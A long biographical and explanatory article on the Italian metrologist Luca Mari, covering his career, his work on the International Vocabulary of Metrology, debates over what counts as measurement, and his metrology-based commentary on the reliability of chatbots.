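# Luca Mari: measurement scientist and commentator on AI

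## Education, university career and standards work

Luca Mari is an Italian measurement scientist. He trained as a physicist, taught for many years at LIUC Università Cattaneo in Castellanza, north-west of Milan, and moved in 2026 to the Department of Philosophy of Università Cattolica in Milan. Much of his specialist work concerns the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), the reference document that defines terms such as "measurement" and "uncertainty". Italians outside his field are more likely to know him as a speaker on artificial intelligence.

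VareseNews' *"Il coso" e noi. L'intelligenza artificiale secondo Luca Mari* (2025) reports on one such talk, in the summer of 2025. Mari opened by explaining that he calls an AI system *il coso*, roughly "the thingummy", to make clear that he does not regard it as a person. The event shared its title with the book on AI he had published with Il Sole 24 Ore, and the newspaper presented it as a philosophical and psychological conversation with little engineering in it.

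Measurement scientists study how far people should rely on a piece of information and on what grounds, a question that every chatbot user now faces. Mari also came to AI with long experience of explaining computers to beginners, in textbooks he began publishing in the 1990s.

### Metrology and its vocabulary

Metrology, or measurement science, is the study of how people define, carry out and justify measurements. In *Measurement Science*, Mari and Petri describe measurement as a bridge between the empirical world and the world of information. For example, weighing a sack of flour connects its weight to the statement "2 kg". Metrologists want to know what must be true of a measurement before a stranger can trust the resulting statement.

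In *Metrology and standardization*, a lecture for the University of Geneva, Mari (2018) works through an example with an invented unit, the "geneva". An object *s* is defined as weighing one geneva, and a second object, *s′*, has the same weight. A third object that balances *s* and *s′* together weighs two genevas. This is enough within one room, but for "two genevas" to mean the same weight in New York, someone there must have an object whose weight they can show derives from that of *s*. Laboratories manage this by calibration. They compare *s′* with *s*, assign *s′* the value of one geneva, and then use *s′* to calibrate the next object. A chain of such comparisons runs from the definition of the unit, through national and working standards, to the instrument on a shop counter. Metrologists call a result traceable when that chain is unbroken and documented.

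Instruments also need calibration. A mercury thermometer shows a length, not a temperature, so a laboratory first exposes it to several known temperatures, records the length of the mercury at each, and draws a curve through the points. The user can then use the curve to convert a length into a temperature.

Calibrations and measurements generally carry some uncertainty, which metrologists report with the result. In a value written as 1.23456(3), the figure in brackets applies to the last digit, so in a simplified reading the value might lie anywhere within 0.00003 of 1.23456. Mari adds that anyone who states a result with no uncertainty implicitly claims to convey an infinite amount of information.

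Laboratories can't share any of this reliably unless they use terms in the same way. Metrologists, for example, distinguish between "accuracy", "trueness" and "precision", which sound like synonyms. In *Fundamental concepts of metrology in the perspective of the International Vocabulary*, Mari (2025) told the European metrology association Euramet that measurement is something people do. Experiments therefore can't settle what its terms mean, and people have to agree on definitions. The VIM, first published in 1984, records the agreed definitions, many of which depend on one another. The definition of measurement uncertainty, for instance, uses the terms "quantity value" and "measurand" (the property that a measurement is intended to measure), which have their own entries, so an editor who changes one definition may have to review several others.

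### From Milan and Turin to Castellanza

Mari received a degree in physics from the University of Milan in 1987 and a doctorate in measurement science from the Politecnico di Torino in 1994. The earliest entries in his own list, *Publications*, date from 1989 and cover computer-aided design, the behaviour of dynamical systems, and an introduction to fuzzy sets, which allow degrees of membership. He presented the fuzzy sets paper in Como at the eighth "Giornata della Misurazione" (measurement day), a June meeting he took part in regularly early in his career.

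Between 1991 and 1995 he and M. Cunietti edited six volumes of papers from these meetings, which covered a broad range of subjects for gatherings about measurement. The 1994 volume pairs an introduction to the philosophy of language with the meaning of uncertainty, and the 1995 volume covers "intelligent" measuring instruments. Mari's own interests were broadening too. In 1992 he published four philosophical articles in the electrical engineering journal *L'Energia Elettrica*, on the concept of measurement, the concept of an attribute, the relational nature of measurement, and its objectivity and subjectivity. The last of these topics is central to his later account of measurement.

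Mari's association with LIUC dates back to at least 1994, when his first two publications there appeared. One is a study, with C. Sella, of software for quality management. The other, number 9 in the university's series of papers, is about whether quality is a measurable characteristic. He became full professor of measurement science at LIUC in 2006, according to the university's *Biography and Expertise*.

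By then Mari already held leadership roles. His website lists him as head of the Institute of Quantitative Methods (2005 to 2012), the Institute of Technology (2007 to 2012), the doctoral programme in integrated business management (2008 to 2013) and a research group in management science (2014 to 2015). He also headed two laboratories. Lab#ID (2008 to 2016) worked on connected devices and radio-frequency identification, which uses tags to identify goods at a distance. SmartUp (2014 to 2016) worked on digital manufacturing.

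These were unusual surroundings for a metrologist, and they influenced what he wrote about. Besides papers on the theory of measurement, he wrote studies of radio tags in the fashion industry, ways to measure the performance of research and development, and Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. Managers who want to measure "quality" or "performance" cannot assume, as a metrologist in a physics laboratory usually can, that what they are measuring has the property in question. Mari had been writing about that difficulty since 1994.

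### Simulation, digital making and schools

At LIUC Mari also taught statistical data analysis and systems theory, and for the latter he designed STGraph, a program for simulating dynamical systems. DiDIY Project's *Luca Mari* describes it as an implementation of the state-variable approach. In this approach the modeller picks a few quantities, the "state", that sum up everything about the system's past that still matters. Two rules then do the rest. One gives the next state from the present state *x* and whatever comes in from outside, *u*; the other gives the observable output *y*:

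x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

y(t) = g(x(t), u(t))

In March 2020, weeks into the Covid-19 outbreak, Mari had his engineering students build models of epidemics. Mancino (2020), in *Alla Liuc gli studenti di ingegneria studiano la dinamica di un'epidemia*, explains that too little was known for reliable forecasts, but that the basic mathematics of an epidemic is not complicated and makes a good first lesson in systems theory. This reasoning reflects a metrologist's distinction between a model that helps people understand something and one whose numbers they may rely on. In a model of a simple epidemic, the state could be three numbers: how many people can still catch the disease, how many have it, and how many have recovered. A rule then moves people from one group to the next, day by day.

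His largest funded project was DiDIY, short for "Digital Do It Yourself", which the European Union funded under its Horizon 2020 research programme. It ran from January 2015 to June 2017, with seven partners and a budget of 2 million euros. Mari coordinated the project and led the work package responsible for creating and maintaining the partners' shared framework of knowledge about the subject, a task similar to his work on the VIM.

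Mari wrote two textbooks with Donatella Sciuto and Giacomo Buonanno. *Introduzione ai sistemi informatici*, an introduction to computer systems, first came out in 1997 and reached its sixth edition in 2022. *Informatica e cultura dell'informazione* came out in 2007, with a second edition in 2013. He wrote *Atomi & bit* (2002), on the reasons for going digital, alone. In 2011 he and L. Carimali produced an e-book for a training course on redesigning the secondary-school mathematics curriculum, and in 2022 he co-wrote a short book on play in the classroom. From 2017 to 2024 he was cultural director of idea.lab, a laboratory that a network of schools set up.

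Mari has written or co-written about fifty articles since 1999 for *Tutto_Misure*, an Italian magazine for measurement professionals. One from 2019, whose title translates as "Miss, what's a kilo?", is about how to explain the new definitions of the units. He got much of his practice in writing plainly about technical subjects at the magazine, well before he was asked about chatbots.

### How the VIM is made

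The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which dates from 1997, is responsible for the VIM. It now has eight international organisations as members. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) and the International Organization of Legal Metrology are intergovernmental. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology, set standards. Three more are the international unions of chemists, physicists and clinical chemists, and the eighth deals with laboratory accreditation.

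The committee's Working Group 2 does the drafting, and Mari sits on it as an expert for the IEC. He has to see that the definitions suit electrical engineers and also find wording that a hospital chemist or a trading-standards official can accept, and these aims can conflict. The Joint Committee decides by consensus, which it defines as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Unanimity is not required, but one important member who keeps objecting can hold up an entry, and no single expert can push one through. Mari's Euramet slides accordingly carry a notice that the opinions in them are not necessarily the working group's.

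Revision is slow. In Geneva, Mari cited the 2012 version of the third edition. His *Some invited lectures about measurement science topics* records a plenary talk in November 2023 on the second committee draft of the fourth edition, and in June 2025 he was still directing his Euramet audience to that draft. The pressure to revise comes partly from digitalisation and partly from people who want to evaluate things the early editions were hardly written for, such as psychological and social quantities or properties with no magnitude. Even the definition of measurement has changed from edition to edition.

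Mari also wrote the software for the online versions of the VIM and the related vocabulary for legal metrology as part of his work as an IEC expert. Being able to browse the definitions on screen is important because the VIM's entries depend heavily on one another.

### Offices, current and former

The table is based on Mari's website because several other profiles are out of date. IMEKO is the International Measurement Confederation, UNI is Italy's general standards body, and CEI is its electrical standards body.

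| Body | Mari's role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| JCGM Working Group 2 (VIM) | Expert for the IEC | Current |
| Task Group on Fundamental Concepts in Metrology, Consultative Committee for Units | Chair | Current |
| Society for the Study of Measurement | President | Current |
| UNI-CEI 500, "Metrologia" | Chair | Current |
| IEC Technical Committee 1, Terminology | Chair | Former |
| IEC Technical Committee 25, Quantities and units | Secretary | Former |
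| IMEKO Technical Committee 7, Measurement Science | Chair | Former |
| CEI 1/25, terminology, quantities and units | Chair | Former |

Older profiles help to date the former posts. *Metrology and standardization* (Mari, 2014), an earlier version of the Geneva lecture, already lists him as chair of the IEC's terminology committee and secretary of its committee on quantities and units. He still held both posts in October 2018. His IMEKO chairmanship had ended by October 2014. Cutter's *Luca Mari*, written while he held that chairmanship, also lists him as head of the laboratory on radio tags and of the quantitative methods department, which suggests a date between 2008 and 2012.

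According to *On the IMEKO 2013 Joint Symposium in Genoa, Italy*, Mari invited Mark Wilson, a specialist in educational and psychological measurement at Berkeley, to give a keynote at IMEKO's 2011 symposium in Jena. The following summer, Wilson brought Mari to a meeting of the Psychometric Society in Nebraska. They later wrote *Measurement Across the Sciences* with Andrew Maul.

Of Mari's current offices, chairing the task group bears most directly on the VIM. The Consultative Committee for Units advises on the international system of units, and BIPM's *Working Group Members* gives the group the task of identifying the key concepts needed to understand metrology, describing them and their relations in mathematical or logical terms where possible, and putting them in a form that machines can read and act on. The results go to the VIM working group, where Mari also has a seat. Holding both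 positions gives him more influence over the vocabulary than a single expert's seat would, though his proposals are still subject to the consensus rule.

### The move to Università Cattolica

In June 2025 Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore opened procedures to fill five full professorships, including one in electrical and electronic measurement in its Faculty of Arts and Philosophy. Its *Decreto rettorale n. 1810* (2025), which the rector signed on 15 October, approves the outcome and names "Luca Paolo Maria Mari" as qualified for the measurement post. Decrees of this kind give no starting date. Mari lists the new affiliation on his slides for *Framing Issues of Measurement in AI* (2026), a talk he gave in Milan on 15 January, and his website now describes him as full professor with the Department of Philosophy, and at LIUC "until 2026".

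Some other pages still place him at LIUC. LIUC's *Luca Mari* describes him as a professor there and as the current cultural director of idea.lab. Festival dell'Economia's *Luca Mari*, from the economics festival in Trento, also places him at LIUC, but the festival's programme entry for his 2026 appearance, *Pinocchio's artificial intelligence* (2026), places him at Cattolica.

Mari had been working with philosophers at Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore for well over a decade, though a philosophy department is an unlikely place for an engineer's discipline. Alessandro Giordani, who teaches there, co-wrote with him a general model of measurement, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2010, and more than a dozen later papers. In 2021 the two helped organise a lecture by the historian of economics Mary Morgan on how to weigh and measure complex wholes, which the university announced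 on its philosophy pages.

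## What counts as a measurement

A teacher who says she has measured a child's reading ability claims more than one who says she has formed an opinion of it. *Measurement Across the Sciences* (Mari, Wilson and Maul, 2023) uses this contrast to introduce the question behind much of Mari's research, which is what entitles the first statement to more trust. People rely on measurements whenever they buy food, take medicine or enter a building, mostly with good reason. Psychologists and examiners also call what they do measurement. The worst case, according to the book, is that members of a field talk of measuring without knowing why measurement deserves trust, which could hold the field back and weaken public confidence in measurement elsewhere.

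Mari came to the question from physics, and Wilson and Maul came from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. All three admit that they were once unaware of each other's field. They want a definition of measurement that falls between two they reject. The permissive one counts producing information about something by any rule at all, so a remark that one's well-being has improved this year would qualify. The strict one counts only ratios between a quantity and a unit, which rules out most psychological testing. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that philosophers agree on little about how to define measurement or what sorts of things people can measure.

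### The VIM's definition

The current official definition dates from the VIM's third edition. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement* defines measurement as experimentally finding at least one value that people can reasonably assign to a quantity. A quantity here is a property with a magnitude, such as length or temperature. "Experimentally" is used broadly to include models and calculations as well as direct physical comparison.

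The word "reasonably" is important to the definition, and one of the notes helps to explain it. Measurement requires a description of the quantity that suits the purpose, a procedure, and a calibrated measuring system that operates according to the procedure. A guess at the length of a table may be right to the millimetre, but it meets none of these requirements.

Another note excludes nominal properties, which sort things into classes without order or magnitude, from measurement. The third edition's examples, which IMEKO reproduces, include the sex of a human being, the colour of a paint sample and the sequence of amino acids in a polypeptide. Under this note, identifying a patient's blood group isn't measurement, however carefully a laboratory does it.

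### Why a number is neither enough nor required

Mari, Maul, Wilson and David Torres Irribarra (of the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile) dispute the assumption behind that exclusion in *Quantities, Quantification, and the Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Measurement* (2017). They argue that quantification, or putting a number on something, is neither sufficient nor necessary for measurement.

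The case against sufficiency starts from the premise that people trust measurements more than guesses, and that this trust is part of what the word conveys. It adds that many ways of producing numbers deserve no such trust, such as announcing that one is thirty per cent happier than yesterday or judging by eye that a stranger is 1.75 metres tall. Even a method that gives consistent results may not deserve it. In an example borrowed from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, each person's postal code is divided by his or her shoe size. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same number, but it tells them nothing. Yet the psychologist S. S. Stevens defined measurement in 1946 as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules, and later excluded only random assignment. By his definition the postal-code calculation is a measurement. Anyone who finds that absurd needs a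 definition that requires more than assigning numbers by a rule.

The claim that measurement requires quantification has two forms, one about the property being measured and one about the result. The first form holds that people can measure only quantities. The authors trace this idea to Euclid, who wrote that a smaller magnitude "measures" a larger one when it fits into it a whole number of times, as 3 measures 12. This is a mathematical relation that involves no instrument or physical object, but later writers took it as an account of measuring. In 1748 the philosopher Thomas Reid even defined quantity as whatever people can measure. The authors conclude that the link between measurement and quantity is a historical convention, not a logical requirement.

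The second form of the claim is that a measurement must at least produce a number. But a quantity can be evaluated non-quantitatively. An inspector who checks only whether a rod is between one and two metres long gets a yes or a no, although length is a quantity. The authors argue that anyone who still insists on numbers must either give up on trustworthy accounts of everything non-quantitative or build a second set of concepts, parallel to those of measurement, to cover it.

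The argument against sufficiency is hard to reject, but the argument against necessity is weaker. It shows that nobody has to reserve the word "measurement" for quantities, but doing so might still be useful. At present, when readers learn that a property has been "measured", they can assume that its values at least have an order. They could no longer assume this under Mari's wider definition, so its benefit has to come from applying the same discipline to the additional cases it covers.

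### Nominal properties and the fourth edition

That gain is clearest in a medical laboratory. A technician can't report a blood group as "A, plus or minus something", but she does need reference samples whose group is known, a procedure that another laboratory can repeat, and some idea of how likely she is to have misclassified the sample. Metrologists have long worked on the equivalent problems for quantities. Mari wrote about measurability "beyond units" in *Tutto_Misure* in 2013. He published a proposal for a harmonised treatment of nominal properties in the journal *Metrologia* in 2017, and in 2020 he and three co-authors published a paper on the foundations of uncertainty in evaluating such properties.

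Mari's working group on the VIM took up nominal properties after a JCGM decision in May 2017, according to JCGM's *Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology* (2018). The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* has a new chapter with twenty entries on these properties and their "examination". Most of the entries have a counterpart in the vocabulary of measurement. The property under examination is called an "examinand", by analogy with "measurand", and other entries cover examination uncertainty, examination calibration and examination traceability.

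Mari has therefore got about half of what he argued for. Nominal properties now have a full place in the draft vocabulary of metrology, but after consulting the member organisations, the drafters kept the existing definition of measurement, which excludes nominal properties. The new chapter closely resembles the parallel set of concepts that he and his co-authors had presented as an unattractive option in 2017. In JCGM's *Template for comments and convener's observations* (2023), one ISO reviewer had already complained that a note confusing measurement with examination left the VIM's central notion "unnecessarily blurred". The working group disagreed, saying that people do sometimes use the word "measurement" in different ways. Ordinal properties, which have an order but no meaningful differences or ratios, still count as measurable, as they did in the third edition.

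The text is close to final. The second draft attracted more than 750 comments. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee decided on 23 January 2026 to put the next version to a six-month vote of the member organisations. Voters could still suggest editorial changes, but the committee will hold substantive technical comments for a later edition. ISO and IEC ran their ballot from 21 April to 14 July. BIPM's *JCGM-WG2:VIM* (2026) lists the working group's next meeting for 7 to 11 December 2026.

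The draft leaves open a dispute about uncertainty. The existing definition describes measurement uncertainty as a parameter for the spread of the values. Some metrologists want to define it instead as the "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement", which is not a mathematical entity. About 900 people attended a webinar on the proposal in July 2025. Of the 450 who gave an opinion, two-thirds were in favour, but half also wanted more justification before they made up their minds. According to JCGM, its two working groups couldn't agree, so the older definition stays.

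### The definition in *Measurement Across the Sciences*

Springer published the book in 2021 and an open-access second edition in 2023. In it, Mari and colleagues look to the structure of the process for what makes measurement trustworthy, rather than to the kind of property measured or the kind of symbol produced. They call measurement "an empirical and informational process that is designed on purpose". Its input is "an empirical property of an object", and its output is "explicitly justifiable information" in the form of values of that property.

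The definition requires an empirical process, so someone has to interact with the object. Roman Morawski, a measurement scientist in Warsaw who wrote one of the book's two forewords, recalls an old student joke about finding the height of a building with a barometer. The student offers the barometer to the administrator in exchange for the building's plans. He may get the correct height, but he hasn't measured the building. The process must also be "explicitly justifiable", which excludes the judgment of an expert who is usually right but can't show why.

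The justification has two sides. Object-relatedness, which the authors also call objectivity, is the degree to which a result depends only on the intended property. A thermometer that also responds to air pressure falls short of it. Subject-independence, or intersubjectivity, is the degree to which a result means the same to everyone. Metrologists secure it for physical quantities through shared units and traceable standards. Both are ideals that no real measurement fully reaches, and the authors call a measurement "bad" when it falls too far short of them for its purpose. The same kitchen scale can thus be good enough for weighing flour but not for dispensing drugs.

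### A thermometer and a reading test

Mari and his co-authors divide direct measurement into steps in their Hexagon Framework. With an alcohol thermometer, the first step is transduction, in which the object's temperature produces an observable effect, the position of the alcohol in the tube. The user then matches that position to a mark on the glass and reads off a value of length. An earlier calibration allows the user to convert that value into a temperature.

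Suppose that the height of the alcohol above the zero mark, *x*, is proportional to the temperature *T*:

T = kx

A laboratory puts the thermometer in baths at 20 °C and 40 °C and finds the alcohol at 40 mm and 80 mm, so *k* is 0.5 °C per millimetre. A user who later reads 74 mm can infer a temperature of 37 °C. If the reading has an uncertainty of 0.4 mm and the laboratory's value of *k* one of 0.0025 °C per millimetre, and the two are independent, they combine as follows:

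u(T) = √[(k · u(x))² + (x · u(k))²] = √(0.20² + 0.185²) ≈ 0.27 °C

The result is 37.0 °C with a standard uncertainty of about 0.3 °C. A full account would include other contributions, such as the heat that the thermometer takes from the object. It would also include definitional uncertainty, which comes from a vague description of what is being measured. For example, "the temperature of the room" is vague if the air by the window is colder than the air by the door.

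A reading test looks nothing like this, so Mari and colleagues use an imaginary yes/no thermometer to connect the two. Its alcohol doesn't move below a threshold temperature and jumps to a fixed height at or above it. One such thermometer can sort objects into only two groups, but two of them, with thresholds at 20 °C and 30 °C, can sort objects into three: below 20, from 20 up to 30, and 30 or above. Test questions, which psychometricians call items, work in a similar way. In one item from Frederick Kelly's 1916 reading test, someone holding red, green and yellow papers puts the red and green ones on a chair, and the reader has to say which colour is left. Each answer is either right or wrong, and a series of increasingly hard items sorts readers into finer groups.

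Real readers are less tidy than thermometers, though, and sometimes fail an easy item and pass a hard one. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch dealt with this by replacing the sharp threshold with a probability. In his model a reader of ability θ answers an item of difficulty δ correctly with probability

P = exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, in units called logits. A reader of ability 1 has a probability of 2.718/3.718, or about 0.73, of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly. When ability and difficulty are equal, the probability is one half.

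An examiner has to work backwards, from answers to ability. Suppose a reader gets three out of five items right, and the examiner already knows the difficulty of each. The standard estimate is the ability at which the model also predicts three correct answers on average, which in this case is about 0.59:

| Item difficulty (logits) | Probability of a correct answer at ability 0.59 |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.93 |
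| −1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 |
| **Expected number correct** | **3.00** |

The standard error of this estimate is about 1.1 logits, so five items give very little information about one reader. With fifty items, ten at each difficulty, and thirty correct answers, the estimate would be the same and the error would fall to about 0.35.

The step that corresponds to calibration is the earlier work of finding the item difficulties. Psychometricians give the items to a large group of readers and fit the model to their answers, and they call this calibration too. But the laboratory tests its new thermometer in baths whose temperatures are already known, and a chain of comparisons connects those temperatures to the definition of the unit. Psychometricians usually have no reader of known ability, so they estimate difficulties and abilities from the same set of answers and fix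 the zero by convention, often at the average difficulty of the items.

In the model, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is θ − δ, so a reader of ability 1 is ahead of a reader of ability 0 by one logit on every item, easy or hard. The model never holds exactly in practice, but if it did, the comparison between two people would not depend on which items they took. This independence is a form of object-relatedness, and examiners can check for it by comparing results from different items.

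### Whether the properties exist

If the input of a measurement is an empirical property, that property has to exist. Mari and colleagues are realists about such properties. They hold that the mass of a body or the reading ability of a person, if it is measurable at all, belongs to the world and is not just a concept that people use to organise their observations. They give the example of temperature, which has many effects. A rise in temperature makes alcohol expand, and temperature differences produce voltages in certain circuits. When instruments based on such different effects give compatible results, a common cause is a good explanation. They call their view "model-dependent" because people need a model of the instrument to say which property it responds to, and that model can be wrong.

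Robert Mislevy of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, wrote the other foreword, and he is less sure that reading ability meets this criterion. Children who grew up with pets may understand a passage about a dog on a road differently from children who have learned to fear strays, so the same item can be easy for one group and hard for the other. Tests from different publishers can each rank readers reliably and still give different results. He wonders whether the property exists at all for people whose answers fit no common pattern. He finds the book's proposal "satisfying if not definitive", and it makes sense to him if he treats properties and measures as "cognitive tools" for analysts.

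This assessment is friendly, but it gives up much of the realism. If reading ability is a useful approximation for most readers rather than a property each of them has, then "measuring" it differs from measuring temperature in more than precision. The authors write that they don't expect everyone to accept their realism. They can reply to Mislevy that their two criteria can be met to different degrees, so an examiner can find out how far a given test meets them, and for whom.

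### The case for a stricter definition

Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist and the best-known defender of the strict view, makes a more hostile objection. He defines measurement as discovering or estimating the ratio between a magnitude of a quantitative attribute and a unit. Whether an attribute is quantitative is then an empirical question, and some attributes may not be. Michell charges that psychologists assumed the attributes they studied were quantitative and built tests without looking for evidence that could have proved them wrong.

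He has also raised a difficulty for models like Rasch's. If answers depended only on ability and difficulty, and not on chance, each item would work like a thermometer that shows only whether the temperature has passed a threshold, and the results would give only an order. The equal units of the logit scale come from the distribution the model assumes for the random element. A test with less noise would therefore, oddly, carry less quantitative information.

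One reply is the 2017 argument that measurement doesn't require quantities. If that's correct, psychologists may be measuring even if Michell is right about ability. But calling the results measurements doesn't justify everything people infer from them. A parent who hears that a child's reading ability rose from 80.2 to 91.8 units will suppose that a gain of 11.6 means the same anywhere on the scale, which isn't justified if the scale gives only an order.

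The history of temperature is a better reply, because nobody had to prove that temperature was a quantity before building a thermometer. People began with only "warmer" and "colder". Early instruments showed that temperature had changed but not by how much. Fixed points such as the boiling of water then made numbered scales possible, but ratios on those scales weren't meaningful. 40 °C is not twice as warm as 20 °C, and the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 104 and 68. Ratios became meaningful only with thermodynamics and an absolute zero at −273.15 °C. Psychologists may be at an early point on the same path, but they can't know that in advance. Chemists once had theories about phlogiston, which turned out not to exist, and Mislevy asks whether reading ability will turn out to be more like phlogiston or more like velocity.

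Supporters of the representational theory of measurement start instead from relations that people can observe among objects. Rods, for example, can be longer or shorter than one another, and people can lay them end to end. The theorist states conditions under which numbers can mirror these relations, so that the longer rod gets the larger number and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their separate numbers. A further proof shows which other assignments of numbers would work equally well, and so which arithmetic is meaningful. For length, one can multiply every number by the same constant, as in converting metres to feet, without changing any ratios. On this view, describing measurement as a well-designed process leaves out the main requirement, a demonstration that arithmetic on the numbers is justified.

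Mari has argued against this theory since at least 2000, when he published "Beyond the representational viewpoint". One problem is that real comparisons break the theory's rules. If an instrument can't detect differences under 1 mm, and three rods differ in steps of 0.6 mm, the first rod matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third. If matching rods must get equal numbers, no set of numbers can reproduce that pattern. In 2007 Mari and Sergio Sartori proposed solving this with traceability, which shifts the emphasis from relations between objects to how people organise their comparisons.

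The two sides also disagree about what a result means. Giordani and Mari (2023) describe the representational interpretation of an equation such as "the mass of A = 0.1234 kg" as a convenient way to report that a mathematical entity represents an object. In the book, Mari and colleagues take the equals sign literally. For them, the mass of A and 0.1234 times the kilogram are the same mass, identified in two ways. The draft fourth edition of the VIM, from ISO/IEC, now has the same interpretation. It works well for mass, which has the kilogram as a reference. For reading ability, someone would first have to define what one logit is an amount of, in terms that don't depend on a particular set of items and readers.

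## From measurement to ChatGPT

Mari had been writing about artificial intelligence for almost thirty years before newspapers asked him about it. His publications include a 1994 paper on what "intelligence" means when applied to measuring systems and a 1995 annotated bibliography on intelligence and artificial intelligence. In 1999 he and A. Balsamo wrote about how to evaluate the software inside "intelligent" instruments. He returned to the subject in 2018, in an article with R. Ruffini on how AI might change human work, and in 2019, when he compared natural and artificial understanding. These are a few of his more than two hundred publications, and he wrote them for engineers and managers.

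### Data without theory

A second group of essays, which began in 2017 and was mostly written with Dario Petri, dealt with large collections of data. In *La cultura metrologica tra dataismo e post-verità*, Mari and Petri (2021) describe two ideologies that such collections encourage. "Dataists" take data to be an objective picture of reality and treat everything else as biased opinion. Believers in "post-truth" start from the respectable idea that incompatible theories can fit the same evidence and jump to the conclusion that there are no facts.

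Mari and Petri place measurement between the two. They point out that even someone using a calibrated thermometer has to assume that it still behaves as it did on the day of calibration. That assumption is a model, so the data have not "spoken for themselves". But the reading still limits what anyone can reasonably believe about the temperature, whatever their opinions.

In *Measurement, Dataism and Post-Truth Ideology*, whose English version dates from October 2022, Mari and Petri admit that dataists have had some real successes, such as machine translation. Expert systems built on explicit linguistic rules had failed at it, but neural networks trained on multilingual texts did it well while "leaving the box closed". The drawback was the loss of causal explanations, since the reliability of such a system is "only a matter of goodness of data fitting". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November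 2022, and the same trade-off became a public concern.

The thermometer example counts against extreme dataism, but a moderate dataist can reply that a network, given enough examples, may learn whatever model it needs without anyone writing the model down. Mari soon said something close to this himself.

### The interview of January 2023

On 4 January 2023 Mari told the local news site VareseNews that only weeks earlier he would not have believed he could converse with an artificial entity as he just had. The article, *Quando l’intelligenza artificiale arriva a ChatGPT che capisce molto il mondo* (2023), reports that he had used ChatGPT since the start of December, partly to write software. He found the code almost always correct and knew of no person who could have answered him so consistently.

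Mari was used to programs that play chess better than people and to search engines that hold more information than anyone could absorb. ChatGPT surprised him because it behaved as if it "understood". It picked up allusions to earlier remarks and offered suitable examples, though it also made frequent mistakes.

His explanation begins with children, who ask "why?" without being taught to. People can store only a limited amount of data, he argued, so they look for a few general rules, often about causes and effects, that sum up many cases. Neural networks learn from large amounts of data instead of a few rules, which makes them "cognitively alien" to us. ChatGPT showed that this approach can work if the network is complex enough and there is enough data. But because the network and the data are both so complex, nobody knows exactly how it works. The reasons it gives a particular answer are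 statistical, and in his view it makes little sense to investigate them. He compared doing so to asking someone why they said something and being offered a scan of their brain.

The contrast is overstated for humans, since children learn most of the grammar of their first language from examples, before they can ask "why?" about anything. But it does capture a practical difference. When a person states a rule, others can check it, which an ordinary user can't do with a network's parameters.

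Mari then set out four situations in which people judge information online:

- On a website, the site itself supplies context, much as a newspaper's title or an author's name does.
- With a search engine the context is less explicit, and users have to learn to look for clues such as the page's address.
- With a secondary source open to anonymous contributors, such as Wikipedia, it can be hard to establish whether the information is valid.
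- With a chatbot, the data come from a context that is completely inaccessible.

He concluded that everyone needs to learn to recognise "socially reliable" information.

The fourth situation soon became less distinct. By that summer Mari was using a version of ChatGPT with a plug-in that could read web pages he chose. When a chatbot works from a known page, the user regains some of the missing context but still has to check that the answer matches the page.

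### Where measurement comes in

The link between "socially reliable" information and metrology is a fairly safe inference, although Mari did not make the connection in the interview. *Cos'è la metrologia, insomma?* (Mari and Petri, 2017) had used almost the same expression, *affidabilità sociale*, for public trust in measurement results. Mari's closing remarks in the interview, about collecting data, interpreting them as information and generating knowledge from it, also follow the scheme of the 2021 essay.

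He made the connection himself in *Tutto_Misure* that August. *Una breve introduzione ai sistemi di intelligenza artificiale nella prospettiva della metrologia* (Mari, Bertolotti and Petri, 2023) matches each of the two main faults of chatbots to one of the two criteria of a good measurement. False statements are a problem of objectivity, because the output doesn't correctly refer to its object. Answers that nobody can explain are a problem of intersubjectivity, because people cannot all interpret and justify them in the same way. Metrologists have established ways of dealing with both problems, but the article describes them as open for chatbots.

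The first match is convincing, but the second is looser. A nurse can trust a thermometer without knowing how it works, because a laboratory has compared it with known temperatures. She and her colleagues share a standard, and an explanation of the mechanism would add little. Good tests might similarly help people agree on how far to trust a chatbot, even if its workings stayed obscure.

### The Ada strategy and the Alan strategy

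In later talks Mari explained the same change through two historical figures. His slides for *In dialogo con un'intelligenza artificiale* (Mari, 2025) quote Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In what Mari calls the "Ada strategy", a programmer works out the solution and the machine carries it out. The "Alan strategy" comes from Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that one might build a child's mind and educate it instead of imitating an adult's. In this strategy, now called machine learning, the machine learns its behaviour.

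The 2023 article explains how a neural network learns. The network is a function with adjustable parameters, Y = f_P(X). Its trainers collect examples, each with an input and an expected output, and give the parameters starting values. The system computes an output, compares it with the expected one, and changes the parameters to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the fit is good enough.

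A network with one parameter is enough to show the process. Let the function be y = px, and let the only example say that an input of 2 should give 6. If *p* starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low. A common rule, gradient descent on the squared error, changes *p* in proportion to both the error and the input:

p_new = p + 2η(y_expected − y)x

With a step size η of 0.1, *p* becomes 1 + 2 × 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 2.6 and the output becomes 5.2. After another round, *p* is 2.92 and the output is 5.84, so *p* is approaching 3, the correct value, which nobody gave the system. For a chatbot, the examples are texts cut in two, with the first part as the input and the second as the output to predict. In 2024 Mari estimated that the largest networks had between a billion and a trillion parameters.

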